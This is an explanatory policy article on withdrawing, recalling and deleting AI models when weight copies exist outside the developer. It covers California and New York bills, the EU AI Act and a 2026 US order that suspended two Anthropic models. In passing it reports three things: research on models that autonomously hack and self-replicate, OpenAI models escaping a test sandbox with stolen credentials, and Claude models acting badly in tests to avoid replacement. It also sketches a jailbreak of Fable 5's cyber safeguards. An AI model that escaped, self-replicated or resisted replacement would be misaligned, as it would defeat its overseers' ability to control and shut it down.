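# Shutting down or recalling an AI model when copies exist outside the developer

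## What withdrawing an AI model involves

Withdrawing an AI model means ending its use after release. A developer may do it by choice or a government may order it, usually because of a danger that nobody caught in testing. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how a developer should respond when it discovers such a danger. Most of the responses are mild, such as blocking some users, capping the number of requests or filtering the answers. Shutdown is the last resort, but companies have used it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took its Galactica model off the web after three days because it generated fabricated information.

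Many proposals for making AI safe depend on shutting a model down and assume that someone can do it. The developer can if the model runs only on its own computers. But a model is a file that is easy to copy, and a copy on someone else's computer keeps working whatever the developer does.

### Weights, training and inference

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine which output each input produces. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the weights as what the model has learned, in numerical form. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

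Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in an enormous number of examples, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

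Running a finished model to get answers, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Serving millions of customers still takes a great deal of hardware, but a person who wants the model for private use needs very little and doesn't have to pay for the training, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

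### Why a service can stop and a file cannot

Most leading commercial models run on servers that the developer or a business partner operates. Customers send questions through a web page or an API (an interface for software) and receive answers, but the weights never leave the servers. If the servers stop responding, every customer loses the model at the same time.

A developer can let people use a model without giving them the model file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The developer can also change or withdraw that access later, which matters because the dangers of a new technology are hard to forecast.

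An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Users who download it have their own copies of the file, and NTIA concluded that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access". Such models run on people's own computers and need no internet connection, as WYSU (2026) reported, so the developer also cannot monitor how people use them. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a network in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server from which someone could remove the file.

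Developers have tried partial release, with little success. Researchers at Microsoft were worried about offensive replies from their chatbot, DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane considers this no solution, because the model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

### Suspending, withdrawing, recalling and deleting

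People use "shutdown", "withdrawal" and "recall" almost interchangeably, and some statutes add their own definitions. The terms cover four different acts, and a developer can complete one without completing the others.

Suspending access is the mildest form of withdrawal. The developer stops answering requests but keeps the weights, so it can restore the service later. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from distributing them to any foreign national. The company disabled the models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it apologised to customers for what it believed was a misunderstanding. A suspension can be partial. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who keep access during a suspension.

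Withdrawing a model from supply means that the developer stops providing it, removes any download page, and accepts no new customers or licences. This ends public use of a model available only through a server. If the model file was published, withdrawal closes the official source but doesn't affect existing copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can also take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still get a copy that someone else saved or reposted.

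Recalling a model means retrieving or disabling the copies that other people already hold. Laypeople usually take "withdrawal" to mean this, though it is the least common result of withdrawing a model.

Deleting a model means destroying its files. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this from taking the model off the market and from cutting power to the machines that run it, since the model is still there when the power returns. Similarly, a developer that retires an old model may end the service but keep the weights.

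Deletion is also hard to prove. Training routinely leaves many copies of a model, because the developer runs instances of the weights on different chips and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at various stages of training. Barnett argues that a developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another government. Tamper-proof logs would not be enough, because it may be possible to extract weights from the hardware without leaving an entry in the log, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett is concerned with rival states that expect each other to cheat. A domestic regulator might accept an audit backed by penalties, but no known method would satisfy rival states, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

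Car and drug recalls are a poor guide to withdrawing an AI model because the maker can track the physical items involved. A carmaker knows how many cars it built and can identify each by the number stamped on it, and a drug company can trace a bad batch by its number. Each car brought in leaves one fewer faulty car on the road, and a pharmacy that returns a box of tablets no longer has it. The maker can therefore subtract what has come back from the total to estimate how many faulty items are still in circulation.

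A developer can't tell how many copies of a model's weights remain by counting the ones returned, because a person who hands back a file may have kept another or passed it on to people the developer has never heard of. Some copies will also differ from the original. NTIA notes that users train downloaded models further on new data, store their numbers less precisely to save space, remove parts of them, and merge them with other models. A search for files identical to the original would miss all of these altered versions. Researchers are working on hidden marks in the weights and on tests of whether one model descends from another, but Bengio and colleagues report that creating marks that survive modification remains an open problem.

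An AI model that runs on a server is easier to recall than a car because its host can change it for all users at once, while a carmaker needs longer to repair every car.

### Where copies can be, and who can stop them

Custody, meaning practical control over the machines that store or run a copy, determines whether that copy can be withdrawn. An outside copy is on machines that neither the developer nor the relevant regulator controls. The table lists copies from closest to the developer to furthest away.

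| Where the copy is | Who can switch it off | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Ends the service, cuts the power or deletes the files |
| Saved training checkpoints | The developer, if it has kept track of them | Deletes each one, with no sure way to prove that none is left |
| A cloud partner's data centre | The cloud partner | Stops the service at the developer's request or on a government's order |
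| A licensed customer's own machines | The customer | Turns the model off, if a contract, a court or its own judgement requires it |
| Public downloads | Each person who has one | Deletes it; hosting sites can stop only new downloads from their own pages |
| A thief's machines | The thief, a company renting out the machines, or the police | Ends the rental or seizes the hardware, once someone has found it |
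| Machines to which a model has copied itself | The owner or operator of each machine | Finds and removes that copy, machine by machine |

A developer may need a cloud partner's help to withdraw a model that the partner hosts. Amazon, for example, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each company's models in accounts that the company cannot enter. Stopping a model there therefore probably takes Amazon's cooperation. This should be easy to get, since Amazon is an identifiable company under contract. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on shutdown procedures with such partners before anything goes wrong.

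Withdrawing a model from licensed customers is harder, and in 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed in court about how much control a developer keeps over a model once these customers have it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government argued in a filing that the company could try to disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour, before or during military operations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026). Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" and cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

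Anthropic and the Pentagon were litigants with an interest in the outcome, and their claims overlap less than they seem to. A developer could alter a model before delivery even if it could do nothing afterwards. Anthropic responded to that concern by saying that the Pentagon can test models first. If Anthropic is right that it can't alter a model after deployment, a copy on a customer's closed network is technically as far out of the developer's reach as a stolen one. The legal difference is that the customer is known and a court can give it an order.

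That advantage disappears if the weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, not counting leaks, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. Barnett accepts that the authorities might intervene before the weights spread further if a thief had shared them with only a few people. The authorities would then have great difficulty confirming that no other copy existed. Monitoring the developer after the danger is discovered would not help with weights that had already been stolen.

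The last row of the table covers the newest case, self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this as an AI agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some current models can do this in tests against deliberately weak targets, and warns that containing such a model would mean disabling every copy. The owners of the machines could disable the copies but might not know they were there.

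People who agree on these facts draw four different conclusions from them. Some think it is worth requiring developers to shut down the copies they still hold, even though this doesn't reach the others. Work by O'Brien and colleagues supports this view. They urge developers to keep control of access, and concede that their measures are largely unenforceable for open models. Others, such as Barnett, think recall is no longer possible once the weights escape, so governments should prevent the most dangerous models from being trained. A third group would stop outside copies through the clouds, hosting sites and chips they depend on, and can cite NTIA's remark that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A fourth group thinks withdrawal orders can do more harm than good, because they cut off law-abiding users and leave everyone else with the model. The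 reporter Tony Peng has made that argument against a US ban on open weights. Tech Policy Press quotes his argument and rejects it, comparing it to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them.

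## What shutdown and recall rules require

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred the largest AI developers from training a model until they had the ability to shut it down. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its drafters had to decide which copies of a model a developer must be able to shut down, and they changed their minds more than once in seven months.

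The laws that California and New York have passed since then contain no such duty. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to recall a model, but it does not define what recalling a model means.

### SB 1047's shutdown clause, draft by draft

SB 1047 applied to very large models, which it called "covered models". At first, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), plus any model of similar ability. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model would not have a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. Without that certification, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

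Wiener introduced the first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February. It defined full shutdown as ending the operation of the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Rented machines counted too. A derivative model could be any copy, altered or not, or a copy combined with other software. A person could be an individual, a company or any other non-governmental group, so only copies held by governments were clearly outside the clause.

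The drafters did not specify which person they meant. If they meant any person, a developer would have needed a way to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop, which no developer has after publishing the weights. The clause would then in effect have banned publishing any covered model that lacked a safety certificate. If they meant the person who owed the duty, a developer would have needed a way to stop only the copies on machines it owned or rented.

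The second reading is more plausible. The bill also gave a shutdown duty to companies that run very large data centres, so the drafters needed a word that fitted both kinds of company. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, also thought this had been the intention from the start. A developer about to publish a model that had cost $100 million to train would still have wanted this made explicit in the bill.

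The early text would also have let the state's attorney general ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This remedy was stronger than a full shutdown, which ended only the model's operation and would not have required deleting a file that sat unused on a disk.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which senators had when they considered the bill on 2 April, described full shutdown as a "kill switch". The term was misleading because it suggests a device inside the model that works wherever the model runs, and the bill described no such device.

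The California Legislature amended its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) ten times before passing it, five times in each house. In the version the Senate passed by 32 votes to 1, full shutdown covered machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person". On 5 June, the Assembly replaced those words with developers of original models and operators of computing clusters (very large sets of linked machines in data centres), so full shutdown no longer covered anyone else's machines.

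The June amendment also excluded any model obtained under a licence that was not "granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and was not separately negotiated. Open-weight developers use licences of this kind, which let anyone who accepts the standard terms download the model. The exclusion would have mattered most in the cloud, where customers ran open models on rented hardware in a cluster operator's custody. Without it, the operator's shutdown would have had to include those models.

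The reporting requirement narrowed in the same way, so a developer no longer had to report what happened to copies outside its own custody. thezvi considered these changes a clarification of what the bill had meant anyway, but said that a model with open weights cannot be shut down and that the bill now excused developers of such models from a duty they could not have met.

Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition in the three-part form that survived. According to the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee said that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control", and that the models people download would not contain "an immutable kill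 switch".

The wording did not quite match the assurance, because the phrase about control applied to derivatives and not to the covered model itself. The legislature had closed that gap by the end of August. Section 22602(k) of the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, limits the duty to any training run and to covered models and derivatives that a developer controls.

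The California Legislature did not define "controlled", and the word may have narrowed the clause more than anyone intended. Earlier drafts had covered machines in a developer's custody, control or possession, including rented ones. It is unclear whether a developer controls a copy that a cloud partner such as Amazon hosts. A court would probably have looked at the contract. If the developer could tell Amazon to stop the model and Amazon had to obey, the developer would seem to control that copy. It would not seem to control a copy on a military customer's closed network that it can neither see nor reach.

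The duty was also milder than its nickname suggests. Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to be able to shut a model down, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when doing so. The developer had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its own written safety protocol, and the section itself did not list any.

A separate clause barred developers from using a model or offering it to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. In practice, a developer that discovered such a risk after release would have had to stop offering the model, regardless of its protocol.

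The explicit power to order deletion disappeared from the bill over the summer. The Assembly committee still listed it in June, but the enrolled bill mentions only injunctions, damages and any other relief the court thinks appropriate. A judge might have ordered deletion under that last phrase, but a developer would have had better grounds to resist than under the February text, which named deletion explicitly.

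### A theft under the enrolled bill

Suppose an intruder copies a covered model's weights from a developer in San Francisco on a Monday and stores them on a server abroad. The developer finds traces of the intrusion on Wednesday.

The developer must first decide whether the theft is reportable. Under section 22602(c)(2), the theft, inadvertent release or escape of the weights is a safety incident if it demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm. The theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably qualify. The developer has 72 hours from when it learns of the theft, or learns enough to reasonably believe it happened, so it must tell the attorney general by Saturday.

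The shutdown duty, by contrast, does not cover the stolen copy. Section 22602(f)(1) classes an unmodified copy as a "covered model derivative", so the thief's file has the same legal status as the copies on the developer's own servers. But the developer only has to be able to shut down the derivatives it controls, and it does not control a server abroad. It therefore complies if it can switch off its own copies. It has to actually switch them off only if its protocol names theft as a reason for a shutdown or the model has become too risky to offer at all.

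The thief may then alter the model, perhaps by training it on new examples to remove its refusals. The definition of a derivative includes a copy that someone has trained further with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, the cost condition excludes every modification that costs $10 million or less, including most of those a thief would want to make and many that the developer makes to its own models. A court would probably have read the $10 million as part of the upper limit on further training.

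Above that limit, California's law treats the person doing the further training as the developer of a new covered model, who must be able to shut it down. Someone who stole a model and spent more than $10 million training it further would have this duty, and would also need a safety protocol and an annual audit.

The reporting duty also weakens as the stolen copy passes from one person to another. The developer must report incidents that affect the covered model or the derivatives it controls. If the thief sells the file to someone else a month later, that sale affects a derivative the developer does not control, so the developer probably has nothing new to report, even if it learns of the sale.

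A developer could have been liable for harm done with a stolen copy that it had no duty to shut down. The bill counted harm as critical harm only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model caused or enabled it. Because storage is on that list, a developer that guarded its weights carelessly could arguably have been liable for what a thief did with them. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. The bill thus gave developers a reason to prevent theft, but no way to undo it and no duty to try. Operators of computing clusters could still have stopped some stolen copies, because the bill required them to be able to cut off a customer's models if that customer rented enough hardware to train a covered model.

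### California and New York after the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to the legislation tracker at Tech Policy Press. In a passage quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection did not address which copies a developer must stop, and because of the veto, no court ruled on the scope of the shutdown clause.

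Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires disclosure. Developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations) with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law does not prescribe a particular standard for these disclosures.

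An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", with no duty to maintain that ability. The committee's list of the bill's duties in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it, does not include the disclosure requirement. A developer may describe a shutdown procedure in its framework, and would then have to follow it, but a framework without one can also be lawful.

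New York's RAISE Act was not in force in December 2026, although it is often mentioned alongside California's SB 53 as if both were. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they bring the act into line with California's law and give New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The act does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

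Both states ask developers to report certain incidents, but they have become much less interested in stolen weights than SB 1047 was.

| Rule | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled text (2024) | If the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | In force |
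| RAISE Act, original text (2025) | If the theft is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, amended text (2026) | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The original text from the New York State Senate listed theft and escape of the weights in almost the same terms as SB 1047. The amended text adopts California's newer definition, which counts a theft of weights only if someone dies or is hurt. New York kept its shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

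SB 1047 would have required the San Francisco developer in the example to report the theft by Saturday. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report it until it results in an injury or a death. Catastrophic harm also triggers reporting, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion. A few million dollars' worth of fraud committed with the stolen model would not meet either test.

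SB 53's emergency provision does not fill the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes faster reporting for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or injury, and the statute sets the deadline at 24 hours. But the provision applies to a "critical safety incident", and a theft meets that definition only after it has hurt somebody. Taken literally, the 24-hour deadline cannot start between the theft and the first injury, when it would be most useful.

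The legislature deliberately narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm, one of a series of changes made to win over opponents. The narrowing has some merit, because an agency that hears about every suspicious login will learn to ignore the reports. But a theft of weights is rare and easy to recognise once a developer has confirmed it, so including all such thefts would not have added many reports.

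Timing matters more for stolen weights than for most other stolen property because, according to Barnett, the authorities' only chance to act is while only a few people have the file. A law that applies only after an injury will usually apply too late. Most developers would probably call the police anyway, but the law does not require them to.

Events in July 2026 showed how high the reporting threshold is. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the hosting site Hugging Face. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because nobody had died or been injured and the harm was not catastrophic. Nobody reported a theft of weights in that case, but the same threshold would apply to one, and the state would depend on the developer to disclose it. Reports under SB 53 go to the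 Governor's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so even a reportable theft might not become public.

### The European Commission's power to request a recall

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models (large models that can do many different tasks) separately from the products companies build with them. The Act calls a company that puts such a model on the European market a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models itself instead of leaving this to national authorities.

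*Article 93*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission to request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its ordinary obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A request to reduce a risk requires a prior evaluation of the model that has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. The text attaches no such condition to a recall, which is odd because a recall is the harsher measure. A provider facing a recall without an evaluation would probably argue that nobody could yet know whether the recall was necessary.

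The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may begin a case by inviting the provider to a "structured dialogue", but it does not have to. If the model is one with systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments, such as adding safeguards or limiting who can use a dangerous ability. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider that fears a recall therefore has a strong reason to offer less drastic commitments first, and the Commission has a reason to accept them, because they are quicker to obtain than a contested recall.

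If the talks fail, the Commission can make its request, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026.

Fines take time, and a model can keep helping people attack hospitals in the meantime. The European Commission set rules for its proceedings in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before its powers began. Under these rules, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing before the Commission can fine it.

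In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the regulation allows interim measures before any proceedings start. The Commission can order the provider to keep the model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop for a general-purpose model, and unlike Article 93 it lets the Commission order action rather than request it. Because it requires such a finding, it might not cover a provider that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

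The Commission can also reopen a closed case under Article 6(2) of the regulation if the measures it requested prove ineffective, the provider breaks its commitments, or the systemic risk changes significantly. A recall that left thousands of copies in circulation could count as ineffective. It is much less clear what the Commission would then request.

### What "recall" means for a model

Article 3 of the AI Act, as adopted, defines recall as a measure aimed at getting an AI system back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use once deployers have it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The article defines withdrawal as a measure aimed at preventing a system already in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

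Both definitions are about AI systems, though, and the Act distinguishes systems from models. According to its preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The definitions suit Article 79, under which national authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. Article 93 uses the same two verbs for models but doesn't adapt their definitions. A court would most likely apply the definitions by analogy, because there are no others to apply and the Commission's power would otherwise be meaningless.

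The analogy works well for some copies and badly for others. The easiest case is a service that runs on the developer's own servers, where ending access in Europe would be both a withdrawal and a recall. The provider could keep serving the rest of the world, because the Act governs the European market. The definition of recall also fits a licensed customer with its own copy, because the customer received the model from the provider and uses it professionally. The provider could use any rights under its contract to have the copy disabled, or at least ask the customer to disable it if it has no such rights.

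Published weights are harder to recall because, once the official and hosted downloads are gone, the provider can only ask people who already have the file to delete it, and often has no right to insist. Many open-weight developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably grants its permissions to anyone who keeps to its terms. A person who downloaded the model for private use isn't a deployer, so the definition of recall may not cover that copy, even by analogy.

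A provider has even less control over a stolen copy. It never made that copy available to anyone, has no contract with the thief and may not know where the file is. It can do little more than go to the police and give cloud companies and hosting sites a way to recognise the original file. If the Commission requested a recall and the provider took all these steps, a fine would be hard to justify, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence and the Act defines recall by a measure's aim rather than its result. A provider can therefore comply fully with a recall request even if the stolen copy keeps running.

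EU law does cover negligence before a theft. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect those models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay. They may show that they comply by following the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code gives them five days to make a first report on a serious security breach, including one in which the weights leave the developer's systems, even if nobody has been hurt. On this point the EU is closer to SB 1047 than to the law that California eventually passed.

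Article 93 is addressed only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to order a data centre to disconnect a customer or a third party to delete a file. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 relied on export controls instead, but it was also addressed to the developer.

### Retired models

Developers often shut down models for reasons unrelated to danger. Running an old model takes up chips that a newer one could use, so the developer announces an end date, gives customers time to move, and then stops answering requests for the old model. The advance notice is called deprecation, and the planned shutdown is called retirement.

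Retiring a model usually doesn't delete its weights. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. After many users complained, it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, which was possible only because it still had the weights.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included some users' attachment to particular models and researchers' interest in studying old ones. In some tests, Claude models facing replacement had acted badly to avoid it, and Anthropic hoped that a less final form of retirement would give them less cause to do so. It also said that models might have interests of their own, though it was unsure about this.

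A thief can still steal and use a retired model, because retirement does not change its weights. Retirement does remove some opportunities for theft. A model in service has to be loaded on many connected machines, while an archived one can be kept encrypted and offline in a few places, with access limited to a handful of people. The developer then has to maintain that protection for decades, even though the model no longer brings in revenue. Anthropic's promise also does not specify who would look after the weights if the company failed or another company bought it.

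The rules require little at this stage. A model that nobody is running already satisfies every version of SB 1047's definition of full shutdown. Under the enrolled bill, developers would still have had to report thefts, but they would have had to submit the annual statement of compliance only while the model or its derivatives remained in use or available for use. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". That phrase probably covers the weights of a retired model if the developer never published them, even if customers used the model for years. The Commission has little to request under Article 93, since the provider has already taken the model off the market and the remaining copies are its own.

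Deleting the weights at retirement would remove one target for thieves, but it could make it harder to identify a copy that was already out. Investigators who find a suspicious model on a seized server need something to compare it with, ideally the original. A developer that has destroyed the original may be unable to tell them whether the model is its own.

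## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and most customers did not get them back until 1 July. Commerce relied on export law because, unlike the European Commission, it has no power to recall AI models.

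### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

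The government knew about the release in advance, according to accounts from sources close to Anthropic. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source says the company had told officials about it several times and they had not objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a source says the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

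On the Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, since it is a major investor in the company and rents it computing power.

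The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave other models the same task, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

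David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export law only when the company refused. Four members of Congress later asked Commerce whether it had requested a voluntary pause before issuing the order, and when. The answer matters for future cases because a government that can get a model withdrawn by asking has less need of an untested legal power.

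### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which begins, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed that licence before sending either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

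A foreign person here means any foreign organisation, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own employees. It did not cover American customers, and Anthropic cut them off only because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian living in Texas could also be a foreign person. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship at sign-up could have complied without a worldwide shutdown.

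Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Strictly, this was a suspension rather than a recall, because Anthropic's customers had no copies to return.

The models stayed up for a few hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. and ran a script that sent it a short greeting about once a minute. His log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), shows that Fable 5 last answered just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, about four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter, the script received an error message that the model was not available. The log covers only one customer's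 account, so others may have lost access somewhat earlier or later.

Anthropic also had to stop the models on its cloud partners' services. At 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same day (GitHub, 2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry must have cut off access too, because on 30 June Anthropic named both among the services where it still had to restore Fable 5.

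There is no public sign that any official checked whether Anthropic had complied. Checking the public service would have added little, since anyone with an account could see that the model had stopped responding. But the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models inside the company, and outsiders could not see whether they had stopped. For that restriction, the government apparently relied on the company's word and the threat of penalties. It did not ask Anthropic to delete the weights, so it did not have to verify deletion, which would have been harder.

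### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, and Commerce relaxed it two weeks later. In a 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

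Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who could use the models. The government could approve Mythos 5's users one organisation at a time, whereas Fable 5 was meant for anyone who signed up.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based this on a new risk assessment and three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

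Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban, unless officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

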